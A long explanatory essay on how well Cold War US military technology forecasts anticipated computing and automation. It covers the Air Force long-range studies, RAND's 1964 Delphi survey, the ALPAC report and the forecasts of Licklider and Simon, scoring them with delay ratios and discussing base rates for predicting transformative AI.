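# How well Cold War military technology forecasts anticipated computing and automation

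## Who made long-range military forecasts, and how a forecast is scored

Long-range military technology forecasts are predictions of which weapons, machines and scientific capabilities will exist ten or more years ahead. They are made by or for armed forces that have to decide now what to develop. From the 1940s to the 1990s, the US armed services and research institutes that worked for them published many of these forecasts. Some gave dates for computers, automation, robots and machine intelligence, and most of those dates have passed, so readers can check them. People who now predict when transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive have few finished cases to test their judgement against. Old forecasts offer them a base rate, which is how often, or how late, predicted events happened in a set of comparable past cases.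 Forecasters call that set the reference class, and which cases belong in it is usually open to dispute.

### Why the services looked decades ahead

Many military forecasts look eleven to thirty years ahead, compared with one to five for most business forecasts, because weapons take so long to develop. According to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), a major American weapons programme takes about two decades to go from concept to first operational use. The underlying science often takes another ten years or more. *A Preview of the Technology Revolution*, an article from the early 1980s in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives two examples. Research on laser-guided munitions began in the early 1950s, and American forces first used them in Vietnam. The Air Force started work on fly-by-wire, which replaces a pilot's mechanical controls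 with electrical signals, more than twenty years before it deployed the F-16 fighter. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of U.S. Air Force Preacquisition Technology Development* (2011), the time needed to carry out large government development programmes had more than doubled in thirty years.

In *How Forecasters Forecast*, a radio interview with an Air Force officer who worked on forecasting methods, Martino (1971) said that how far ahead a forecast should look depends on how long a decision-maker takes to act and how long the action takes to have effect. A company about to launch a product may need to see one or two years ahead. A research director who starts a programme this year has to guess what the world will be like when it finishes.

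At a 1967 symposium, whose proceedings appeared as the U.S. Air Force's *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, Marvin Cetron and Donald Smith described how the Navy used forecasts in setting its research budget. In their made-up example, a project aims to detect submerged submarines at 20 miles. Evaluators rate its value to naval warfare at 11.4 points and judge its chance of technical success, partly from forecasts, at 0.9375. They multiply the two to get an expected value of about 10.7, then compare it with the scores of rival projects. An overly optimistic forecast would therefore raise a project's score and steer 1967 money towards equipment that the Navy expected to reach the fleet between 1975 and 1980.

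Nobody claimed that such long-range forecasts were reliable. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) defended them by arguing that governments already planned ten to fifty years ahead when they bought weapons or rebuilt cities, and so relied on somebody's intuition about the future. In their view, governments might as well collect those intuitions systematically from people who knew the field.

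### The bodies that made the forecasts

Five names recur.

- RAND, a research institute in California, began in 1946 as a project for the Army Air Forces. Its founders, according to RAND (1996), wanted researchers to have ready access to decision-makers, protection from service doctrine and, as far as possible, the choice of their own subjects.
- The Hudson Institute is a think tank that Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, helped to found in 1961. Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote its best-known forecast, *The Year 2000*.
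- The Air Force set up a large study group about once a decade, in 1945, 1957–58, 1964, 1975 and 1986, to look one to three decades ahead.
- DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research, dates from 1958, when it was ARPA. It pays outside laboratories to build things, so its dates are mostly goals.
- The National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, assembles panels of outside experts when a government department asks for advice.

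The Air Force series began in September 1944, when Henry Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Karman to consider air power in five, ten or sixty-five years. Von Karman chose 33 academic colleagues. *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn 1988), the Air Force's official history of the five studies, describes how independent scientists steadily lost influence after that. By 1986 all of the roughly 200 contributors were Air Force employees. They considered all 900 ideas that arose in their own offices, but rejected without formal review 90 per cent of the 1,100 that came from outside. Such a group is likely to be well informed about projects already under way but poorly placed to notice other developments.

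### Four kinds of statement

Readers often lump together as "predictions" statements that make quite different claims.

An expert survey reports what a panel believes. The best-known type is the Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The summary usually gives a median date (half the answers fall before it and half after) and a quartile range (the span that holds the middle half of the answers). For example, Gordon and Helmer's panel initially gave a median of 1975 for reliable weather forecasts, with quartiles of 1972 and 1988. Martino described the quartiles as a measure of how much the panel disagrees. They do not show how unsure each expert was, and a panel can agree closely and still be wrong.

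A trend extrapolation extends a measured curve. Martino used the efficiency of lamps, from the paraffin candle through kerosene to Edison's carbon filament, which follows a fairly straight line when plotted against the date of each invention. The line gives a level of performance for a future year, but not the device that will reach it. Martino thought the line could have been used in 1940 to forecast something like the gallium arsenide diode, though apparently nobody did so. The National Academies' *Overview of Technology Opportunities*, a 1997 forecast of naval technology to 2035, did the same for computing by extending the growth in speed of the fastest machines, which had been 60 per cent a year, or about a hundredfold per decade. Anyone who extrapolates a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue to do so.

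A scenario describes a future that could happen, so it isn't wrong if that future doesn't arrive. Time's *The Futurists* singled out Kahn's "scenario writing", in which the writer dramatises several alternative situations. A scenario becomes a forecast only when its author says that it is likely, and scorers disagree about which wordings qualify. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, excluded statements with "may", "could" or "perhaps" as non-forecasts. But where an author had written that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, Kott and Perconti recorded that it would be available by 2020. The same sentence could therefore count as a failed forecast in their study and be excluded from Mullins's.

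A goal is a dated aim set by a body that is paying for the work. In the 1971 interview, Martino called the 1961 pledge to put a man on the Moon before the decade ended a "very famous" forecast, and the moderator objected that it was a goal. The objection was fair, because an agency that wants money or urgency has reason to name an earlier date than its staff privately expect, and a missed goal may mean only that the money stopped. The spending also makes the event more likely, so a goal met on time is weak evidence of foresight. Many military statements fall somewhere between a goal and a forecast. Cetron and Smith wrote that fuel-cell power plants with a two-year life were "possible to achieve" by 1980, which leaves open whether anyone would pay for them.

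### Scoring one item several ways

Some forecasters reject scoring by accuracy altogether. Gordon and Helmer said they were mapping possible futures rather than predicting a single one. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, proposes judging a forecast by whether it helps planners separate genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. This standard fairly describes what a good forecast can do for a planner, but it doesn't show how much to trust a predicted date, and the Navy's formula required a number.

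In an invented example, twenty experts estimate in 1970 when an army will have a truck that drives itself in a road convoy. Ten answers fall before 1990 and ten after, so the median date is 1990. Five fall before 1985 and five after 2000, so the quartile range is 1985 to 2000. The horizon, the number of years from when a forecast is made to the date it names, is 20 years. In this example, a self-driving truck passes its qualification tests in 1995, and army units begin to use it routinely in 2004.

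| Scoring rule | Event that counts | Year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30% of the horizon either side of 1990 (1984–1996) | Truck passes its tests | 1995 | Right |
| Same rule | Units use it routinely | 2004 | Wrong |
| By 1990 | Truck passes its tests | 1995 | Wrong |
| Inside the quartile range (1985–2000) | Truck passes its tests | 1995 | Right |

The margin in the top row is a success window. Mullins set it at 30 per cent of the forecast's length, which allows 3 years either side on a 10-year forecast and 6 on this one. A forecast can also fail because the technology arrives too early. If the truck had passed its tests in 1978, the forecast would have been scored wrong under this window, but right under a rule that checked only whether the truck existed by 1990.

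The definition of the event can matter as much as the margin. Kott and Perconti used technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step US government scale of maturity. They required TRL 8, at which an actual system exists and has passed its tests. They did not require TRL 9, at which the system has also worked in real missions, because that depends on whether a war breaks out. They also accepted systems that were on commercial sale or in experimental use. This is a sensible test of whether engineers can build something, but a lenient one for readers interested in its effects on armies or economies, which come with wide use. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit, so a truck that could follow a road but not avoid obstacles might score 0.5.

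The delay ratio measures how far off a forecast was, which a pass-or-fail rule does not. It is the number of years until the event happened divided by the number of years forecast, both counted from the date of the forecast. A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as forecast. The truck forecast scores 25/20, or 1.25, if the tests count as fulfilling it, and 34/20, or 1.7, if routine use does. Mullins measured error in years instead, so a 5-year miss counts the same on a 10-year forecast as on a 40-year one.

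In Gordon and Helmer's survey, each expert gave the year by which they thought an event had an even chance of having happened. If the experts judged well, about half of their dates should turn out too early, so an event that happens later than forecast does not necessarily mean the forecast was bad.

A success rate also needs to be compared with the rate for blind guesses, because a wide enough window will catch some of them. Mullins estimated that rate by assuming that an event is equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, the longest forecast in the sample (36 years) plus the largest error kept in it (23 years). With a margin of 30 per cent of the horizon on either side, a 20-year forecast has a window of 1 + 2 × 0.3 × 20 = 13 years, so a blind guess succeeds 13 times in 59, or 22 per cent of the time. The average over all horizons is 21 per cent. It falls to 8 per cent if the margin is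 10 per cent of the horizon, and rises to 33 per cent if the margin is half the horizon. The calculation assumes that every event eventually happens, so it overestimates how often guesses succeed if some events never do.

### Two traps

An unrealised item is a forecast event that had not happened when the scorer checked, though it may still happen later. Because it has no arrival date, it has no error in years or final delay ratio, and averages of those measures exclude it. In Mullins's analysis, for example, only 19 of 58 expert-survey forecasts had an arrival date. Those 19 events happened on average about six years earlier than the experts had forecast. That average alone would make the experts look pessimistic, but it leaves out two-thirds of their forecasts.

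In an invented example, five forecasts made 50 years ago each named a date 20 years ahead. Three came true, with delay ratios of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and two have not come true yet. The average of the three is exactly 1, which makes the forecasts look on time on average. But the other two ratios are already at least 50/20, or 2.5, so the average of all five is at least 1.6. The median of all five is 1.2 and will not change, because the two unknown ratios are already higher. The median of all the forecasts is therefore safer than the mean of those that came true, as long as more than half have come true. Otherwise, the median can only be reported as a lower bound.

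Omissions are a more serious problem and harder to correct. An omission is an important technology that arrived without the forecasters having mentioned it. A success rate computed from the forecasters' list cannot include it, so a cautious author who names ten safe developments can score 100 per cent while missing every technology that mattered. Kott and Perconti admitted that they had not scored omissions, and thought them as serious as false alarms because a country that fails to foresee a weapon may first meet it in an enemy's hands. To count omissions, a scorer would need a separate list of the technologies that turned out to matter, drawn up with hindsight.

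Forecasters knew they would miss some developments. Gordon and Helmer conceded in 1964 that a study like theirs could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs, only narrow down the dates of advances already foreseen. The National Academies panel expected its own mistakes to be "mostly of omission". It gave computing as an example, writing that forty years earlier even the best technical minds had missed how fast computers would grow and how much they would change society.

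## 1945 to 1966: the first official estimates for computers and machine intelligence

Official forecasters missed the growth of computing in the Air Force's first three long-range studies, of 1945, 1957–58 and 1963–64. Between the first study and the third, electronic computers went from a wartime laboratory project to ordinary office equipment. The studies covered aircraft, engines, missiles and materials at length, but treated the computer as a part inside a weapon. Smaller groups and individuals estimated when machines would think, and their estimates varied widely.

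### Pilotless aircraft without thinking machines

In December 1944, according to Gorn, Henry Arnold asked von Karman's group to consider a pilotless Air Force. He questioned why men in fighter planes should shoot down bombers, and why an air force should rely on bombers alone for long-range attack, when a factory could build a V-2 rocket in a fraction of the time. In his memoirs, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward New Horizons*, Arnold wrote that the group was to look twenty years ahead, and he listed "airplanes that would move and operate without crew" among the subjects.

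The group delivered its report, also called *Toward New Horizons*, in December 1945. Gorn (1994), in *Prophecy Fulfilled*, reprinted two of its volumes and listed twelve subject headings for the rest. The headings included guided missiles and pilotless aircraft, their guidance, weather, and aviation medicine, but not computing. In the opening chapter of the summary volume, von Karman mentioned computers once, calling their design "a great practical domain of military engineering" in a passage on homing bombs and automatic gun-aiming. He evidently meant devices that calculated where to aim. Two months after the report, the Army unveiled ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer.

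Von Karman expected that automatic control, remote control and homing devices would together solve the problem of pilotless aircraft. He thought these aircraft would take over certain missions but never completely replace crewed ones. His distant aim was a "war machine" made entirely of technical devices but directed by "the mind and staff of some master strategist of the air".

This was a good forecast of flying machines. "Pilotless aircraft" at the time included what people now call missiles, and in August 1945 von Karman had written that unmanned devices would carry destruction "up to several thousands of miles". Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, regarded such missiles as futuristic. Air Force planners sided with von Karman, and the first American intercontinental missiles entered service in 1959. Von Karman also thought atomic engines might give aircraft almost unlimited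 range, but they have never powered a crewed aircraft.

Most of these predictions had no date beyond Arnold's twenty years, so a delay ratio can't be calculated for them. The same is true of the forecasts Arnold gave the press in August 1945. The Evening Star's *Sky Wars* (1945) reported that he predicted supersonic aircraft with or without pilots, missiles able to hit a small target anywhere in the world, and the end of aerial combat "as we know it". John Northrop, the head of an aircraft company, did give dates. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Today in AFJ History* (2013), he predicted in a 1948 lecture that guided missiles would be in military use within two years and would be the "main backbone" of the Air Force's offence and defence by 1960. But in 1960 crewed bombers still made up most of the American long-range nuclear force.

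### No volume, no committee, one panel

In 1957 and 1958 more than 300 people took part in summer studies at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, which the National Academy of Sciences ran for the Air Force, again under von Karman. The final report contained forecasts to 1978. The committees dealt with aircraft, missiles and space vehicles, propulsion, electronics, materials, weapons and the life sciences. According to Gorn, the electronics committee thought an intercontinental missile could be guided to within 1,500 feet of its target. Gorn's account of the committee's findings covers navigation, communications, radar and electronic countermeasures, but not computers as a subject in their own right.

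The omission of satellites at Woods Hole is better documented. Several scientists, including von Karman, wanted to discuss satellites in 1957, but military officials discouraged them, fearing that Congress would see another extravagance and that satellites would take money from ballistic missiles. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October, the Air Force scrapped the 1957 report and asked for a new one. An official forecast can therefore omit an important technology that the forecasters had thought of. Gorn records no similar dispute over computers, perhaps because nobody pressed to discuss them.

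Project Forecast, the third study, ran from March 1963 to March 1964 under Bernard Schriever, the general who had led the ballistic missile programme. Almost 500 people contributed to its 25 volumes, which looked five to ten years ahead. One of its dozen technology panels dealt with data. In the findings, computers appear mainly as a means of guiding missiles and doing other fast, precise tasks. Schriever's staff put most weight on materials and engines. They expected boron filaments, ten times as strong as steel, to cut the dead weight of vehicles by up to three-quarters. They also expected more efficient engines to make possible a giant transport aircraft, which became the C-5 that the Air Force still flies. The crewed hypersonic aircraft they expected in the 1970s has yet to enter service.

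By this time many officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense believed that missiles had made crewed aircraft obsolete. Schriever released some of Project Forecast's findings early to argue against this view, and one of his panels identified more than forty possible new aircraft systems. Colonel Ray Soper, who handled programming for the study, said in 1966 that its purpose had been "to get the Air Force back into the airplane business". Eugene Zuckert, the Air Force Secretary who had requested the study, rejected that account. Schriever was right that crewed aircraft had a future, and von Karman's claim that pilotless aircraft would take over "certain missions" has proved more accurate than Northrop's bolder one.

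Computing got no volume in 1945, no committee in 1958 and one of the twelve panels in 1964. This was probably because the organisers assigned panels to the parts of an aircraft or missile, the sciences behind them and the missions they served. Computers had a role in almost all of these, so no panel had to ask what would happen if computers kept improving. Ignorance of computers does not explain the gap, at least after 1945, since in 1958 the Air Force began to operate SAGE, an air-defence network in which some of the largest computers of the day combined reports from many radars.

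### Licklider's 1980 and Simon's twenty years

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had turned to computing, reported an estimate by an Air Force group that had been examining the service's future research problems. In his words, the group estimated that "it would be 1980 before" artificial intelligence enabled "machines alone to do much thinking or problem solving of military significance". Licklider didn't name the group. The Woods Hole studies fit his description, but other studies might too.

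Licklider used this date in an argument about what to build first. He conceded to enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, to avoid a quarrel, he said, that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. But he argued that for a fairly long period before then, people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. People would set the goals and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. If the group was right about 1980, engineers had about five years to develop this partnership and fifteen more to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

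That remark makes Licklider's argument much sturdier than the forecast. His plan fails only if thinking machines arrive too soon for anyone to benefit from the partnership, and a delay of centuries strengthens it. He needed only a rough estimate of the earliest likely date, which the group gave with the words "it would be 1980 before".

If the estimate is read as a prediction that the event would happen in 1980, it was too early. Military computers in 1980 calculated trajectories and tracked aircraft, but people did the planning. How much too early it was depends on what counts as "much thinking", which was left undefined. The software that helped American planners schedule troop movements in 1991 does not satisfy "machines alone", because people worked with it throughout. It is a better example of Licklider's partnership, which has lasted far longer than fifteen years.

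*J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003), a history of the computing office that Licklider led at ARPA from 1962, describes another group that studied computers in military command systems and reached a similar view of the near term. The group found that people commonly overrated what computers could do, and that a commander's staff must remain "the dominant information processing elements". It still recommended research on better languages for communication between machines and users, and basic research on pattern perception, problem solving and learning.

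Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, expected far more. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a person can do. He meant technical capability, and thought economics would keep people in many jobs. Simon had been a consultant at RAND since the early 1950s and worked with two of its staff, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw. In 1956 their Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, ran on RAND's computer. The General Problem Solver followed, and Licklider cited it in 1960 as a program that might remove some of the limits on what computers could do.

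The two forecasts are only five years apart, 1980 and 1985, but they concern very different events. The Air Force group forecast that machines would do much thinking in one field, while Simon's forecast covered every kind of work, including physical work that his programs did not attempt. Simon's forecast remains unrealised in 2026 because machines still can't do much of the manual work that people do, so its delay ratio is already above 3 (61 years against 20). Simon and Newell had made an earlier forecast with a clear test, writing in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, a delay ratio of 3.9.

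Simon knew more about the subject than almost anyone and had built some of the first programs that seemed to reason. His expertise helped him see that machines could do tasks of this kind at all, which many of his contemporaries denied, but it did not help him predict how long it would take machines to do the rest. Proving theorems in logic is hard for people but suits a computer because the rules are few and exact. Most human work has no such rules.

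### Machine translation: a pessimistic forecast

The Air Force had already begun to buy one kind of machine intelligence, automatic translation. Pigott (1993) explains that American officials worried about Soviet technical progress during the 1950s and 1960s. Many believed they could foresee advances in space technology and atomic physics if someone translated the hundreds of thousands of pages of Soviet technical literature. In December 1962 a committee of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board recommended a machine system that could translate at least 100,000 words of Russian a day. The system, which used IBM's Mark II equipment, was in full operation by February 1964 at the Foreign Technology Division, an Air Force intelligence unit in Ohio, according to the National Academies' *Machine Translation at the Foreign Technology Division, U.S. Air Force Systems Command*. The Air Force had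 met its goal in fourteen months, but the goal did not specify how readable the translations should be.

In April 1964 the president of the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation. The foundation, the Defense Department and the CIA had been funding translation research and wanted advice on whether to continue. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Language and Machines* (1966), became the most famous pessimistic forecast in the field. It is short, with 34 pages of text and twenty appendices that add another 90 (Hutchins 1996).

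The committee's central judgement, quoted by Nelson (1967) in *Science*, was that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". By machine translation it meant translation without human translators or editors. It found the machines' work slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and advised the agencies to support research in linguistics and tools to help human translators. Licklider had recommended much the same division of labour between people and machines. RAND's expert panel, by contrast, had recently given 1972 as its median date for automatic translators.

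The committee was right about the task as it defined it. Machine translation of general scientific prose without human correction was decades away, and a reader who expected it by 1972 would have been badly misled. The committee based its judgement on comparisons of machine output with human translations, which were much better evidence than intuition about what future computers might do.

The report was wrong about whether imperfect translation would be useful. Three years later, the Air Force began using SYSTRAN, a new Russian-to-English system, for scientific and technical texts. Toma (1976), the system's developer, gives this date and adds that the Air Force had come to depend on SYSTRAN more each year and that NASA used it too. The Air Force also paid to improve it, and *Optimization of SYSTRAN System* (Toma, Kozilik and Perwin) describes contract work that began in October 1970. Pedtke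 (1997), writing from the successor to the Foreign Technology Division, said that large-scale machine translation was still running there some 34 years after the Mark II arrived. Toma was selling the system and Pedtke's organisation had benefited from the research money, so neither is a neutral judge of its quality. But an intelligence unit with other sources of translation probably would not have kept a useless system for three decades.

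According to Bostad (1986), in *Machine Translation in the USAF*, engineers, physicists and other researchers at the unit used machine translation to help them keep up with foreign work in many fields, mostly from openly published literature. They also had abstracts, extracts and some journals translated from cover to cover. If nobody had translated an article, a rough machine version was often the only English one available. The committee had compared machine translation with good human translation, which suits a publisher but not an engineer deciding whether a Russian paper on jet engines deserves a closer look.

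A pessimistic forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts by leading funders to withdraw support. The Defense Department was allocating nearly $2.5 million to translation research in the 1964 fiscal year, according to Roberts (1974), and by autumn 1970 the federal government supported only five projects. One of them was the Air Force's contract with Latsec, the company behind SYSTRAN. The report was not the only cause of the decline. Nelson found only a small number of American institutions still working on the subject in 1967, months after the report appeared, and wrote that the bloom was already "off the rose".

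## 1964: RAND's survey of experts on automation

The 1972 date for automatic translators came from a survey that Gordon and Helmer ran for RAND between June 1963 and January 1964. They used the Delphi method, which RAND had devised in the late 1940s. *04 Delphi* (2016), a guide to the method, calls their report a RAND "best seller" and says the method has since been used thousands of times. One of the survey's six panels dealt with automation. Its 25 forecasts range from computerised air traffic control to machines with very high IQs and human brains wired to computers.

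### Four questionnaires

The other five panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five worked at RAND, seven were RAND consultants and 40 came from outside. Well over half were engineers, physical scientists or mathematicians, and one was a military officer. Those who let RAND name them included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the mathematician Richard Hamming, an early authority on computing.

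Each expert answered alone, in four rounds about two months apart, because the organisers distrusted committees. They argued that people in a meeting yield to a persuasive speaker or to the majority, and dislike giving up an opinion they have already stated in public.

The first questionnaire asked the automation panel to name important developments that might come. The second gave a combined list and asked how likely each development was to happen in each of a series of periods. From these probabilities the organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave the development an even chance of happening, and then the median and quartiles of those years. The third questionnaire reported the points on which the panel broadly agreed and invited objections. For the remaining items, it asked for the years by which the development had a 50 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of having happened,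 and it asked anyone far from the majority to explain why. The last questionnaire set out the majority's view beside the dissenters' reasons, and everyone answered again.

Some of the dissenters' reasons were good. One doubted that computers would soon interpret medical symptoms because bacteria and viruses adapt, so the rules for diagnosis would need continual revision. Another expected legal difficulties and political conservatism to delay automatic tax collection.

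The answers converged over successive rounds. For questions asked more than once, the final quartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the original. The automation panel converged least, to 73 per cent of its original range. Its membership also changed considerably, with 42 per cent of participants answering only one questionnaire and 15 per cent answering all four. Some of the movement between rounds therefore came from changes in who answered, and it is impossible to tell how much came from experts changing their minds.

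### The machine that passes an IQ test

In the second questionnaire, the automation panel considered whether computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. At least a quarter of the answers were "never". The science panel considered the same idea and agreed that it would not happen within fifty years, if ever.

Gordon and Helmer suspected that vague wording was causing some of the disagreement. In the third questionnaire, they asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, which fewer than one person in a thousand does. The median forecast moved earlier, to 1995, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, they explained that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median then moved to 1990, and the quartile range narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

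They offered this as an example of what they had hoped clearer wording would do. The final definition is easier to test than most later definitions of machine intelligence. But the first rewording had replaced the event with a different one. A machine could pass an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth, so the panel never agreed on the original question, which was dropped.

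In 1990 no computer could read an IQ test. Language models that accept both text and pictures reached the public in 2023, and by 2026 the best of them could solve far harder problems than IQ tests contain. The exact year in which a machine first scored above 150 is uncertain, because few IQ tests measure reliably at that level and the questions may have been in a model's training data. The uncertainty has little effect on the delay ratio, which is 59/26, or 2.3, for an arrival in 2023 and 2.4 for an arrival in 2026.

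The third questionnaire's range for this item, 1985 to 2025, included 2023. The final range was narrower and missed it by more than twenty years.

### How the automation forecasts turned out

Gordon and Helmer printed exact median dates for some items and drew the others on a chart, in order of date. An item without a printed date therefore falls between its dated neighbours. Automated legal research, for example, is between air traffic control (1974) and automatic management decisions (1979). The table gives such items a range of forecast dates and so a range of delay ratios, counted from 1964.

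An item counts as having arrived once a system that fits its wording is in regular service, or in wide use if the wording includes "widespread". Several dates are matters of judgement. The table leaves out nine of the 25 items because they concern politics or social habits, lump several inventions together, or are too vague to date.

| Item | Median forecast | What happened by December 2026 | Delay ratio |
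|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1975: computers track flights at the main US en-route centres | 1.1 |
| Direct link from stores to banks | 1974–79 | 1974: supermarkets in Nebraska connect to a savings institution | 0.7–1.0 |
| Office automation that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–79 | Not yet | over 4.1 |
| Widespread sophisticated teaching machines | 1974–79 | About 2012: adaptive lesson apps reach a mass public | 3.2–4.8 |
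| Automatic libraries that find and copy material | 1974–79 | 1997: JSTOR, an archive of scanned journals, opens | 2.2–3.3 |
| Automated looking up of legal information | 1974–79 | 1973: the Lexis search service opens | 0.6–0.9 |
| Language translator with correct grammar | 1974–79 | About 2016: neural networks improve online translation | 3.5–5.2 |
| Automated rapid transit | 1974–79 | 1983: driverless metro in Lille | 1.3–1.9 |
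| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Not yet for national planning | over 4.1 |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–90 | About 2023: chatbots answer questions about any complaint | 2.3–3.9 |
| Widespread robot services (refuse, housework, sewers) | 1979–90 | Not yet, apart from robot vacuum cleaners | over 2.3 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2023–26 | 2.3–2.4 |
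| Universal language from automated communication | 1990–2000 | Not yet | over 1.7 |
| Automated highways and adaptive car autopilots | 1990–2010 | 2020: driverless taxis open to the public in Phoenix; no automated highways | 1.2–2.2 |
| Newspapers printed at home by facsimile | 1990–2010 | About 1996: newspapers online, mostly read on screens | 0.7–1.2 |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Not yet: implants restore lost abilities | over 1.3 |

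Eleven of the sixteen developments have arrived, and their median delay ratio is between 1.3 and 2.2. Counting only those eleven makes the panel look more accurate than it was, because it excludes the five that have not arrived. The median for all sixteen is at least about 2, so a typical development took at least about twice as long as the experts predicted. A later study that scored old forecasts put the survey's success rate at 16 per cent.

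The panel's forecasts were most accurate for tasks in which computers store, find or pass on records. Computer systems for legal research, bank links and air traffic control all arrived before the forecast date or soon after it. Driverless trains, which run on separate tracks free of other traffic, were not very late either. The least accurate forecasts were about language, teaching and judgement, and about physical work in places that had not been set up for machines.

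Small differences in wording could change a score completely. The science panel's item was "automated language translators", with a median of 1972. SYSTRAN, which the Air Force began to use in 1969, arguably met that description three years early. The automation panel's item also required "correct grammar", which delays the date it was met by almost half a century. The medical diagnosis item has the same problem. By the early 1970s a program in Leeds was diagnosing patients with acute abdominal pain, and someone who accepts that as automated interpretation of symptoms would call the panel too pessimistic. The table uses the later date because the item isn't limited to one complaint.

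Whether the office forecast came true depends on what the panel meant by "displacement". If it meant that people would have to find other work, a quarter of office workers may have been displaced decades ago, since computers have replaced most typists and many filing clerks. If it meant that a quarter of all workers would have no work, that has not happened in any country. The table uses the second meaning because the panel treated displacement as unemployment.

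RAND has judged the survey more favorably. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, an article on RAND's website, counted automated translators, artificial organs and oral contraceptives among the predictions that came true, and noted that robots had eliminated some jobs. Those things do now exist, but Bauman did not mark the survey down for being forty years off on grammar. The article considered timing only for population, which the panel expected to reach 8 billion by 2100 and which was 7.8 billion in 2020.

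The second questionnaire listed a personal, pocket-sized, high-speed computer and a permanent telephone number for each individual. Neither is on the final chart, which is one of the survey's most important omissions. Gordon and Helmer explained that they had not pursued some questions that seemed relatively unimportant and had drawn widely scattered answers, and these two may have been among them. Somebody on the panel had thought of something close to the mobile phone, but it was lost in the process of reaching a consensus. The science panel did keep a computing item of its own, a central data storage facility with wide access. This is close to how people now use the internet, though the forecast was for one big store instead of millions of connected machines.

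### The panel's own margin for error

The forecasts are better judged by whether the experts knew how wrong they might be than by whether their median dates were exactly right. Three of the 1964 panels gave both the year by which they thought an event had a 50 per cent chance of happening and the year by which it had a 90 per cent chance, which makes this test possible. Gordon and Helmer compared the two years for all events with an even chance of happening by 2000. The 90 per cent year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 per cent year, with most events between 1.6 and 2.0.

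For the IQ machine, the 50 per cent year was 1990, 26 years away. Multiplying 26 by 1.8 gives about 47, so an expert with typical confidence would have been 90 per cent sure that the machine would exist by 2011. For the grammatical translator, the 90 per cent year falls between 1982 and 1991.

A delay ratio above 1.8 therefore means that an event missed its 90 per cent year. If the experts had judged their uncertainty well, about one item in ten would have missed, or one or two of the sixteen in the table. At least eight did: office automation, teaching machines, libraries, translation, management decisions, medical symptoms, robot services and the IQ machine. A threshold of 2.0 gives the same eight. Four items arrived in time. The driverless trains and cars may or may not have missed, depending on the exact forecast date, and the same is true of the universal language. The brain link is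 not due until about 2047. Even if the Leeds program counts as the arrival of automated diagnosis, seven items missed.

The eight misses are not independent, since anyone who underestimated how hard it is to make a computer handle ordinary language would have been wrong about translation, diagnosis and the IQ test. The survey is still strong evidence of overconfidence, because experts who knew they might share such a mistake ought to have named later 90 per cent years. The multiplier needed to cover nine-tenths of the sixteen items cannot yet be calculated, because five of them have not happened after 62 years.

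Gordon and Helmer also reported a rule for how widely the experts' forecasts varied. When a panel's median forecast was *x* years away, the quartile range was on average about *x* years wide, running from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. An event with a median forecast of 2000, 36 years ahead, would have a range of 24 to 60 years, or 1988 to 2024.

As delay ratios, this range runs from 0.67 to 1.67. If the spread of opinion had been a good guide to the real uncertainty, about a quarter of the events would have come after the upper end. At least nine of the sixteen did, counting the eight above and the universal language. The printed ranges for single items were also unreliable. The range for air traffic control, 1970 to 1977, was right, but the one for automatic management decisions, 1977 to 1997, was wrong. The range for the brain link, 1985 to 2600, was so wide that it was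 unlikely to be wrong, but it was no help in planning.

### Weapons, and the worlds of 1984 and 2000

Gordon and Helmer admitted that secrecy handicapped the weapons panel. Members who knew about current projects could not say so, and the others did not know about them. The panel suggested 58 developments and dropped 26 of them, mostly because a majority thought them infeasible or not worth having.

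Several of the surviving 32 involve computers, including accurate correlation of intelligence by computer and an "automated tactical capability", which the panel illustrated with battlefield computers, robot sentries and television surveillance. Gordon and Helmer included the latter in their picture of 1984, so its median date was no later than that. By 1984, American artillery units had computers that calculated how to aim, and many military sites had television surveillance. But South Korea didn't try armed robot sentries on its northern border until about 2010, which gives that part of the forecast a delay ratio of at least 46/20, or 2.3.

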